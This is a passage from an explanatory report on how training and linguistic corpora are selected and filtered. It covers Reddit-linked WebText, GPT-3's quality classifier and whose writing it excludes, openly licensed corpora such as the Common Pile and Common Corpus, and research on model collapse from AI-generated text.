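The method fails if people adopt a word in writing but not in speech. Fourteen of Anderson and colleagues' 34 words never occurred in their podcasts, so speech gives no value of r for those words. Both podcast studies covered only English, and podcast hosts and guests are not typical speakers. The increase was much smaller in the sample from all categories than in science and technology, so a compiler who applied the 44 percent figure to everyone would overcorrect.

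Podcasts also contain some prepared material, such as advertisements and the host's questions. Anderson and colleagues think these are only a small part of each episode, but they couldn't remove them all. Machine-made shows are a growing risk because synthetic hosts can take turns and imitate the hesitations that Yakura and colleagues' classifier detects. These shows probably had little effect on the rise Yakura's team measured up to May 2024, but they could affect later figures.

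Use of "delve" later fell. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and they found that newer GPT models use it much less. Writers who use chatbots may also delete it before publishing. A low count of "delve" in 2026 is therefore no evidence that a collection is free of AI text, and the speech of people who avoid the word doesn't show how they would have spoken without chatbots.

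For a linguist, a word that someone learned from a chatbot and then used in conversation is still human language, so anyone collecting speech should keep it and concentrate on confirming that a person was talking without a script. Keeping the audio as well as the transcript lets later researchers check the voices and transcribe old and new recordings with the same software.

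## Pages linked from Reddit and filters modelled on trusted sources

Developers who train language models need far more text than blogs, subtitles or encyclopedias can supply, so they usually start with the whole web and look for ways to pick out the good pages with little effort. OpenAI used two such methods in 2019 and 2020. It first collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then trained a program to find other pages that resembled those pages, Wikipedia and books. Developers have mostly stopped using both methods, but researchers have measured whose writing these methods leave out, which has rarely been done for whitelists.

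### Letting Reddit users choose the pages

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced WebText, a collection of millions of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI wanted about 40 gigabytes of good text and considered the quality of Common Crawl unreliable. It therefore took every link from Reddit posts made up to December 2017 that had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of at least three. It removed duplicates and non-English pages, and left out Wikipedia because it already had a separate copy.

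WebText was in effect a whitelist of individual pages chosen by Reddit's voters. The voters were unpaid, and the dataset was collected too early to include chatbot text. Anyone using the same rule today would let in AI text whenever a few voters liked it.

OpenAI didn't release WebText, so other people rebuilt it as OpenWebText. They downloaded the pages linked from Reddit, then removed near-duplicates and very short pages, which left 38 gigabytes (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Open Web Text Corpus*, 2021). *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1 percent of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75 percent of its documents. The most common sites included the BBC, the *New York Times*, ESPN, *Wired* and the blogging platforms Tumblr and Blogspot. Reddit's users, who chose the links, were mostly male, younger and liberal.

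In *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, Sharoff (2020) used a classifier to identify the genres of texts in OpenWebText, Wikipedia and ukWaC, a broad crawl of British websites. The next table leaves out minor genres and most mixed texts.

| Genre | OpenWebText | ukWaC | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 42.0% | 19.3% | 0.9% |
| Personal writing | 14.9% | 11.8% | – |
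| News | 5.0% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| Promotion | 2.0% | 11.1% | – |
| Information | 0.9% | 7.8% | 91.3% |

The argument category includes opinion columns, political blogs and discussion forums. The 5 percent share for news looks low for a collection with so many pages from news sites, so the classifier may have labelled some reporting as argument.

Three of OpenWebText's six largest topics covered current affairs, mostly American, and together made up 17.6 percent of its text. "Trump" was slightly more common than "news", and "stdclass", a term from the programming language PHP, was about as common as "wonderful". Sharoff corrects for words like "stdclass" by capping a word's count in any text that uses it unusually often. This stops a few programming pages from distorting the word list, but it doesn't add writers the corpus leaves out.

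Some of these differences have causes other than Reddit's voting. ukWaC comes from a 2005 crawl of British sites, years before Trump's presidency. The shortage of promotional text is easier to attribute to voting, since people seldom upvote advertisements. Sharoff also points out that a collection of popular links emphasises what people read, while a crawl takes pages regardless of their audience. OpenWebText could therefore be a reasonable sample of what Reddit users read in those years but a poor sample of what people write.

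### Scoring pages by resemblance

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a larger model that needed much more text. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), about 60 percent of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl and 22 percent from an expanded WebText. Two collections of books supplied 8 percent each, and Wikipedia 3 percent. The Common Crawl part started as 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly snapshots, and OpenAI kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent.

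To choose those pages, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell its favoured collections (WebText, Wikipedia and books) from unfiltered web pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, with a high score for pages that resembled the favoured collections. OpenAI then selected pages partly at random. As *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) explains, the program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution for each page, and keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 − s. With the usual version of this distribution, which starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page is

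(2 − s)^(−α),

where a higher α makes the filter stricter. The compilers of *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same method with α = 3 and only pages linked from Reddit as their examples of good text. At that setting, a page that scores 0 has a 12.5 percent chance of staying, a page that scores 0.5 has a 30 percent chance, and a page that scores 1 always stays. They kept 24 percent of pages. With α = 9 they would have kept 6 percent, and a page that scored 0 would have had a 0.2 percent chance.

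Unlike a whitelist, this kind of filter can accept a page from an unknown site if the page reads like a newspaper. But it selects texts by their linguistic features, which Lancaster University warns against. It would probably also be poor at removing AI text, because chatbots easily produce the long, impersonal prose that tends to score well.

Compilers of newer open datasets define quality differently. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, filtered mainly by rules about language, length, repetition and formatting. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, the compilers had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate the educational value of about 460,000 pages. They then trained a classifier to imitate those ratings and kept only the pages it scored highly, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. This method selects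 pages by predicted educational value instead of resemblance to trusted sources, but it still favours some registers over others, so a clear explanation of photosynthesis should score higher than a diary.

### Which students' writing scored well

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter would discard, Gururangan and colleagues used American school newspapers, because census data for each school's ZIP code gave them some information about the writers' circumstances. They downloaded 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template. They then kept only articles from 2010 to 2019 in high school papers with at least 100 articles, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, covering every state.

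They had no access to OpenAI's filter, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Their examples of good text were 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3, a collection of copyrighted e-books. Their contrasting examples were 240 million words from a September 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The filter learned which words and short phrases distinguish the two groups, and it correctly sorted 91.7 percent of texts it hadn't seen before.

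In a sample of 10,000 student opinion pieces, subject affected scores the most. Articles entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by about 5.

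Gururangan and colleagues then compared the average scores of 968 schools, adjusting for several characteristics at once. The next table uses their estimates to compare two imaginary schools.

| How the first school differs from the second | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| In a fully urban county, not a fully rural one | +6.9 points |
| 60% of local adults have degrees, not 20% | +2.4 points |
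| Local homes are worth four times as much | +2.0 points |
| It has four times as many students | +1.2 points |
| All four together | +12.5 points |

Each effect is modest, and the measured characteristics together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Public schools are an exception to the pattern, scoring 1.5 points higher than private ones. But a strict filter can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in what it keeps. With α = 3, an article that scores 0.30 has a 20 percent chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.425 has a 26 percent chance. With a stricter α = 9, the chances fall to 0.8 and 1.7 percent, so the second article is about twice as likely to be kept.

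The comparison of schools didn't adjust for subject, so urban students may have scored higher partly because they wrote more about politics. The dataset loses the rural students' articles either way, but balancing the topics would help only if the cause is subject rather than style. The sample also probably misses the poorest schools, which may not have a newspaper website, and the richest, which may have their own platforms.

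A developer might accept these losses if the filter picked out better writing. To test whether it did, Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The scores did not differ significantly. They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks (a correlation of 0.12) and depended much more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, a question that prompts people to write about their own experiences.

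Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The scores depended heavily on genre, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The filter therefore measured something closer to subject and formality, not accuracy or literary merit.

### Which website owners lose their pages

School newspapers are an unusual kind of writing, so evidence from ordinary websites is also useful. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million English-language sites with a page about their owner. From these pages they automatically extracted the owner's subject, country and, for individuals, occupation or other role. They then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site. Five filters scored the page's resemblance to trusted text, one applied rules about features such as length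 and repetition, and four checked whether the page was in English.

For most of the scoring filters, they looked at which pages scored in the top and bottom tenths. If scores were unrelated to occupation, each tenth would contain about 10 percent of each occupation's pages. The next table shows the two roles with the highest shares for four of the filters.

| The filter's examples of good text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
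|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit, Wikipedia and books | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

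Each filter favoured pages by people who write about the topics its examples cover. The Reddit filter put 34 percent of software engineers' pages in its top tenth, so it leans towards technology, much as Kagi's list of blogs seems to. About 20 percent of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" fell in the Wikipedia filter's bottom tenth.

More prestigious occupations tended to score higher on all five resemblance filters, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.23). Individuals did better than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for professional writing. The rule-based filter removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations' pages. Many organisations are shops, whose pages often contain little except product names. A filter that favours individuals overall can still discard a large share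 of the pages by quilters and home inspectors.

The differences in removal rates between regions come mostly from the language filters. One of these, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, even though Lucy and colleagues had already limited the data to pages that another program classified as English. By contrast, the rule-based filter removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia and 26 percent from Northern Europe. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored pages from the Americas only about 0.09 standard deviations higher than comparable pages from Asia, but it scored pages from cleaning and repair businesses 0.57 standard deviations lower than pages about art.

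Lucy and colleagues found two reasons for the language filters' behaviour. The filters sometimes fail to recognise English that contains many foreign names or product names. Many pages also contain two languages, such as an English text with a Chinese translation below it, and a filter that judges the page as a whole may reject it. Dataset compilers could keep more of this English by checking each paragraph separately.

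### A contractor's list of permitted sites

In July 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Surge AI, a company that hires people to help train language models, had a whitelist of websites that its gig workers could use in a project to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples after a model has learned from a large body of text. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* explains that workers could draw on the permitted sites when they wrote prompts and answers. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, the project was meant to make the AI sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the list or helped create it.

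*Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) gives excerpts from a list of more than 120 permitted sites, mainly from universities, medicine, law and finance. The excerpts include ten American universities, among them Harvard and Yale, as well as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Bloomberg, the US National Archives and a collection of United Nations treaties. A corpus drawn from such sites would contain even less casual writing than one drawn from newspapers.

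For the work on Anthropic's model, Surge also listed more than 50 sites that workers had to avoid. They included the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Stanford University and Reddit, whose links had earlier been used to choose pages for another company's model. Quality can hardly explain why Harvard was acceptable and Stanford wasn't. Tom's Guide suspects concerns about copyright or licensing, but the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, which were all on the permitted list, told *Business Insider* that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data.

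### When a model's purpose justifies the choice

Developers can reply that they want text that makes a model useful, not a description of how people write. A representative sample of the web would include a lot of spam and repeated privacy notices. Gururangan and colleagues accept that the best training text may depend on what the model is for, and that some selection is unavoidable. Sharoff likewise thinks Wikipedia's bias suits models that need general knowledge, and OpenWebText's suits models that analyse arguments.

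This is a good defence of the contractor's list, because the workers needed reliable facts rather than a sample of language. Someone writing a model answer about drug doses should consult a medical journal, even though very few people write like one. But the same sites would be a poor source of realistic questions, because patients don't describe their symptoms the way doctors do. A developer can reasonably choose formal sources for a model's answers and still need informal ones so that the model understands the people asking.

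The defence is weaker for GPT-3's filter. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that could do many different tasks after seeing a few examples or a simple instruction, so there was no single use for the filter to suit. A general model's need for accurate text doesn't justify the filter either, because unreliable news scored about as well as reliable news. Very strict filtering can also make models worse at some tasks.

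A developer who relies on this defence should state the intended use and test the model on it, including with text from the kinds of people whose writing the filter removes. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) similarly argue in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that social scientists have to validate a model on their own task, however well it does on standard tests. The defence doesn't work for a linguist who wants to know how often people use a word, because the linguist needs text that matches the population.

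### Putting missing writers back

If a filter has made some groups scarce, a compiler can give their remaining pages more weight, but as with a whitelist, this works only if those pages resemble the missing ones. Suppose half of a group's writing is formal and uses some word 10 times per million, while the other half is informal and uses it 70 times, so the true average is 40. If the filter keeps 90 percent of the formal text and 30 percent of the informal text, the average in what remains is 25. Giving the whole group more weight restores its share of the corpus, but the group's average stays at 25.

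Real filters may cause this problem. Lucy and colleagues checked how a page's score varied with how much it used the vocabulary typical of its owner's occupation. Pages with more of this vocabulary scored higher in occupations that already scored well, but under most filters they scored no higher, or even lower, in occupations that scored badly. The home inspectors whose pages remain may therefore be the ones who write least like other home inspectors.

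Weighting each page separately is better. In the example, the compiler would divide the formal text's weight by 0.9 and the informal text's by 0.3, which brings the average back to 40. Random selection like GPT-3's makes this possible because each page's score determines its chance of being kept. With α = 3, no page gets a weight above 8. With α = 9, a page that scores 0 gets a weight of 512, so a few odd pages could dominate the results. The compiler also needs the scores, which the dataset's builders may not have published. Even with the scores, weighting only restores the mix of pages from before filtering.

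Reweighting the remaining pages cannot correct for a fixed cutoff, because every page that scores below it is removed. The compiler has to go back to the unfiltered text. This is fairly easy for FineWeb-Edu, since FineWeb is also available and the compiler can draw a random sample of the pages that scored too low.

A compiler could also set quotas before filtering, for example by keeping the highest-scoring tenth of pages from each region instead of the highest-scoring tenth overall. This would keep Asia's share from shrinking, but would still select the Asian pages that most resemble the trusted sources. To preserve each region's range of styles, the compiler would have to remove only obvious rubbish, then choose at random from the region's remaining pages.

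Quotas also require information about the writers. Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to 63 percent of their sites, and they studied only sites with a page about the owner. They chose not to identify race or gender, which people state less often, so a compiler couldn't use their data to set quotas for either. To include groups that are absent from the web, compilers have to collect new material, as the British National Corpus did for conversation.

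Restoring the missing groups is harder now than it was in 2020. Many of the low-scoring pages belong to small businesses such as cleaning and repair firms, and He and Govindan found that such businesses often fill their sites with AI text. A compiler who sets a quota for them therefore needs old snapshots or a good detector of AI text.

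## Openly licensed training corpora compared with filtered web crawls

Some developers choose training text by its copyright status, taking works whose copyright has expired and works whose owners let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, for example under the Creative Commons licence CC BY. The result is a kind of whitelist, because someone has to decide which sources state their licences reliably. Papers published in 2025 describe two such corpora, both large enough to train language models. Researchers can therefore train the same model on a whitelist and on a filtered web crawl and compare the results.

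### Two corpora chosen by licence

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of nearly 8 terabytes from 30 sources, mostly in English. Nearly two-thirds of the raw data is computer code, and American patents are the next largest part. After filtering, 1.8 terabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens. To train their own models, they reweighted this text to make the Comma dataset, repeating favoured sources up to six times and using only a quarter of the patents. The Comma dataset is 34 percent research papers and abstracts, 13 percent questions and answers from the StackExchange websites, 13 percent code, 9 percent wikis run by the Wikimedia Foundation, and 0.04 percent news.

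Most of the Common Pile was collected in late 2024. Its oldest court decisions date from the 17th century, but about half of the corpus dates from 2020 or later.

Kandpal and colleagues checked several of their sources by hand because they had found no reliable way to automate the decisions. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. A marker may apply only to a photograph on the page, so they inspected the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the licence covered all of that text. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed speech, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. They admitted web pages by domain, videos by channel and research papers usually individually.

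Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe a larger and more multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens.

| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Culture | 886 billion | Books and periodicals out of copyright |
| Open Government | 407 billion | Laws, court cases, patents, company reports |
| Open Code | 283 billion | Computer programs |
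| Open Science | 281 billion | Research papers and theses |
| Open Web | 73 billion | Wikipedia, Wikisource, StackExchange, YouTube transcripts |
| Open Semantic | 68 billion | Facts from the database Wikidata |

A little under half of the tokens are in English, and eight other languages have at least 10 billion each. Latin, one of the eight, has 36 billion, more than Italian and nearly 80 times as many as Hindi. Cebuano has more than twice as many as Hindi, spread over 6.1 million documents that average under 100 words. Most of these documents are probably the bot-written Wikipedia articles that Brooks and colleagues mention. The amount of text in a language therefore depends on what libraries scanned and what bots produced, and is a poor measure of how much people write in it.

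Common Corpus barely overlaps with FineWeb, a filtered web crawl. Langlais and colleagues checked FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains and found that less than 2 percent of the pages from those domains were also in their corpus.

### AI text in the licensed corpora

Neither team chose its sources to avoid AI text. Kandpal and colleagues left out datasets that language models had generated because nobody has settled whether a developer can legally put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. This rule doesn't exclude a research paper that its authors polished with a chatbot. The filters Kandpal and colleagues list check language, length, scanning errors, offensive content and personal details, but not AI text. The filter for scanning errors removes very improbable text, and text from language models is usually very probable.

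Much of the Common Pile, including the books published before 1929, is too old to contain text written by language models. The rest may contain some. Research papers, where use of the word "delve" rose sixteenfold, are the largest part of the Comma dataset. The StackExchange posts run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Kandpal and colleagues used the March 2025 version of each Wikipedia page, although versions from before ChatGPT were available.

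Common Corpus has an older copy of StackExchange, from The Pile, which predates ChatGPT. But Langlais and colleagues corrected scanning errors in its books and newspapers with a program based on Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. They report that the program rarely changes correct words but may rewrite badly damaged passages rather than just correct them. A newspaper from 1850 can therefore contain phrases that a model wrote in 2024, and a cutoff based on publication date won't remove them. The uncorrected scans are a better source for studying 19th-century English.

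A program produced the text in the Wikidata part by turning database entries into strings such as "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", so neither people nor AI wrote it. Linguists should leave this part out, which is easy because every document has a label for its collection.

### The same small model on different datasets

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. They tested every model on the same seven multiple-choice tests. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the datasets. OSCAR is a lightly filtered web crawl, and The Pile is the older mixture of 22 sources.

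| Test | Subject | Guessing | Common Corpus | The Pile | Comma | OSCAR | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 25 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| ARC | School science | 25 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 38.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 25 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 30.4 | 34.2 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 33 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
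| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 20 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 33.6 |
| PIQA | Practical tasks | 50 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 73.4 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next | 25 | 33.6 | 35.8 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Average | | | 35.7 | 38.0 | 39.2 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

A model trained on the Comma dataset scored higher on all seven tests than models trained on Common Corpus and two smaller openly licensed collections, and higher on five than a model trained on The Pile. Compared with a model trained on FineWeb, it tied on school science and scored 0.4 points higher on academic exams, a difference small enough to be chance. It scored lower on the other five tests, including by 7.6 points on PIQA and 8.3 on HellaSwag.

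These two losses suggest that the Common Pile lacks everyday writing. Many HellaSwag questions come from WikiHow, a website of household instructions, and PIQA draws on a similar site for do-it-yourself projects. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on certain kinds of text, such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, and they accept that the Common Pile has little of this. About 21 percent of the Comma dataset is informal writing from StackExchange, GitHub discussions, a chat service for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and YouTube transcripts, but much of that is people helping each other with software.

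The comparison isn't entirely even. Kandpal and colleagues set the weights in the Comma dataset by training a model on each large source and scoring it on the same group of tests, so they partly tuned the dataset to the tests. FineWeb's developers had tuned their filters this way too, but nobody did so for Common Corpus. Common Corpus was also at a disadvantage because the tests are in English and more than half of its text isn't. The Comma dataset's large amount of code was a disadvantage too, since none of the seven tests involves programming.

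### Larger models trained on licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues next trained Comma v0.1-1T, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. They compared it with five models from 2023 and 2024 that were the same size and had the same amount of training but used unlicensed text. This comparison was looser because the developers of those models had also made different technical choices. The last two columns give averages over all 11 tests and over the nine that don't involve programming.

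| Model | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | All tests | Without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 42.4 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 40.3 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT | 30.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 45.2 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA | 34.8 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 27.8 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 48.6 | 56.4 |

Comma had the highest overall average, but only because of its scores on the two programming tests. Without them, its average is about a point below those of four of the five other models. It came last on HellaSwag, PIQA and OpenBookQA.

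A second version of the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, in two passes through the same mixture. It scored 57.4 on average, ahead of Llama 2 (55.8) and behind DeepSeekLLM (58.8), which both had the same amount of training. But its HellaSwag score was 64.4, up only slightly from the first version's 62.6, while the three models it was compared with scored between 73 and 76. Repeating text from the same list of sources gives a model more practice with the registers those sources contain, but doesn't add the missing ones.

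Openly licensed text is also scarce, as its repetition in training shows. The filtered Common Pile has about 460 billion tokens, roughly 3 percent as many as FineWeb. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model that Kandpal and colleagues included for reference, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and had an average score of 71.3.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and describe them as comparable to other models of their size. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model was comparable on grammar, scoring 79.7 percent on a multilingual test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, against 79.9 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. It did worse on two tests that involve choosing the right ending for a short story or the likely cause of an event, scoring 52.6 and 54.1 percent, compared with 59.4 and 59.3 for Gemma. Guessing would give 50 percent on these two tests, because each question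 has two possible answers. The models differ in much more than their data, but models may well learn more about grammar than about everyday life from old books and government documents.

### The case for filtered web text

In 2023, most developers believed that a good model needed carefully chosen books, papers and conversations as well as web pages. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested this belief using web text alone. They extracted about 5 trillion tokens of English from Common Crawl by removing nearly 90 percent of its documents. They blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent or pornographic, then removed repetitive pages, menus and duplicates. They used a trained classifier only to identify the language and relied on simple rules for the other filtering, partly to avoid the kind of bias that Gururangan and colleagues found in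 the GPT-3 filter.

Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 56.2 percent on six tests after training on 27 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, and 53.4 percent after training on the same number from The Pile. With 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 59.8 and 57.9 percent. Larger models trained only on RefinedWeb matched GPT-3 models trained with similar computing power.

Part of the difference came from cleaning rather than the choice of sources. When Penedo and colleagues filtered The Pile with their own methods and removed duplicates, its score rose from 53.4 to 55.2, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap. The choice of tests also favored web text. The six tests included HellaSwag and PIQA, where web text does especially well, but not MMLU, where the Comma dataset later did slightly better than FineWeb. The two papers' results are compatible because web text is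 better for everyday knowledge while licensed text is about as good for academic knowledge, so which scores higher overall depends on how many tests of each kind the researchers include.

Penedo and colleagues removed Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites from RefinedWeb because they expected people to combine it with separate copies of those sites. They didn't conclude that developers should do without curated sources. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the project's final models trained on 84 percent web text and 16 percent curated text.

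Web crawls have become harder to collect since then. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restricted the crawling of 45 percent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and that the best-maintained sites were more likely to restrict it. If carefully edited sites leave the crawl while sites full of AI text stay, the share of AI text in the crawl will rise even if nobody publishes more of it.

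Some developers still train on older crawls. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a new model whose training data include German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish pages from FineWeb-2, which draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from summer 2013 to April 2024. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report suggest that about 7 or 8 percent of crawlable pages contained AI text in April 2024, and that the older snapshots had much less. Using FineWeb-2 is therefore similar to applying a date cutoff to exclude AI text.

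The FineWeb data that Kandpal and colleagues tested also ended in 2024, so their comparison can't show how a licensed corpus would perform against a crawl from August 2026, when about 24 percent of pages contained AI text.

### Whether AI text harms the next model

The best-known warning about training on AI text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. The models got progressively worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

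When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare language disappears first. Suppose a word occurs once in a dataset, and each model uses every word, on average, as often as its training text did. There is a 37 percent chance that the next dataset won't contain the word, and then no later model can learn it. After ten generations, about 84 percent of such words will be gone.

This result depends on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on short children's stories, either replacing the old data in each round or adding new data to it. Performance declined steadily when they replaced the data but not when they added to it.

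A simple case shows why. Suppose a model only has to learn one number, such as the average length of a sentence, and each round provides the same amount of new text. Random variation in one round's text gives the estimate an error with variance v. If each dataset replaces the last, a new error of the same size is added every time, and after n rounds the variance is nv. If the data accumulate, the text from round n is only 1/n of the total, so its error counts for 1/n as much. The variance is then

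v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.65v. With accumulation, rare words are safe too, because the original text that contains them stays in the dataset.

However, this calculation assumes that models reproduce the word frequencies in their training text. Suppose people use a word 10 times per million, and each model uses it 5 times per million more than its training text did. If the first round of text is human-written and each of the next nine rounds replaces the one before it, the frequency reaches 55 per million. If the rounds accumulate instead, it reaches only 19.6 but keeps rising slowly. Word counts therefore become less accurate even though accumulation prevents model collapse.

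The real web differs from both experiments because people are still adding to it. Suppose developers train each model on a completely new crawl, in which a share k of the words is AI text and people wrote the rest. If each model overuses a word by d compared with its training text, the error in the crawl settles at

kd / (1 − k).

If k is 24 percent and d is 5, the increase is 1.6 per million, so the word's frequency settles at 11.6 per million instead of 10. If k were 80 percent, it would settle at 30. The danger therefore depends mostly on how much people continue to write.

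*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It shows mathematically, for a simplified kind of model, that if even a small fixed share of a dataset is AI text, adding more data can eventually stop improving performance. As with word counts, more text doesn't reduce the error from contamination. How soon this limits a real model depends on how different the AI text is from human text.

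Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb, looked for harm from AI text in actual crawls. It trained two small models on text from each Common Crawl snapshot and compared test scores across snapshots. It also counted phrases that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", as a rough measure of AI text. Its 2024 blog post on FineWeb reported that these phrases became much more common in snapshots after ChatGPT's release, while test scores did not fall and even seemed to improve. The company concluded only that AI text didn't seem to do drastic harm. The snapshots also differ in other ways, such as which sites the crawler visited, and the newest came from early 2024, when there was much less AI text than now.

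In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to test larger shares of AI text. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model and the rest was ordinary web text, large training runs reached the same performance five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The researchers generated their text specifically for training, so the results may not apply to blogs filled with AI text to attract advertising.

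These experiments give developers little reason to train only on whitelisted sources just to avoid AI text. The Comma models scored 8 to 15 points lower on HellaSwag than most of their rivals, and nobody has shown a comparable loss from the AI text in an ordinary crawl. A developer worried about AI text can use a detector or older snapshots and keep the crawl's everyday writing. Copyright is a better reason to accept the lower scores that come with a licensed corpus.

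### What test scores leave out

Multiple-choice test scores don't help a linguist decide which corpus better represents how people write, because they record only whether the model ranked the right answer first. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent, and each of the three others less, gets the same mark as one that gives it 95 percent. A model's estimates of how often people use a word can therefore be badly wrong even if it gets full marks.

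*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that filtering FineWeb for educational value raised a model's MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and its ARC score from 46 to 57 percent. The researchers also used *perplexity* to measure how well each model predicted different kinds of text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

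| Text to predict | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in the "white" group | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in the African American English group | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on the filtered corpus scored better on exams, but it was about twice as uncertain as the other model when predicting tweets, a weakness the exams did not reveal. The increase in uncertainty was largest for African American English, which both models predicted worst.

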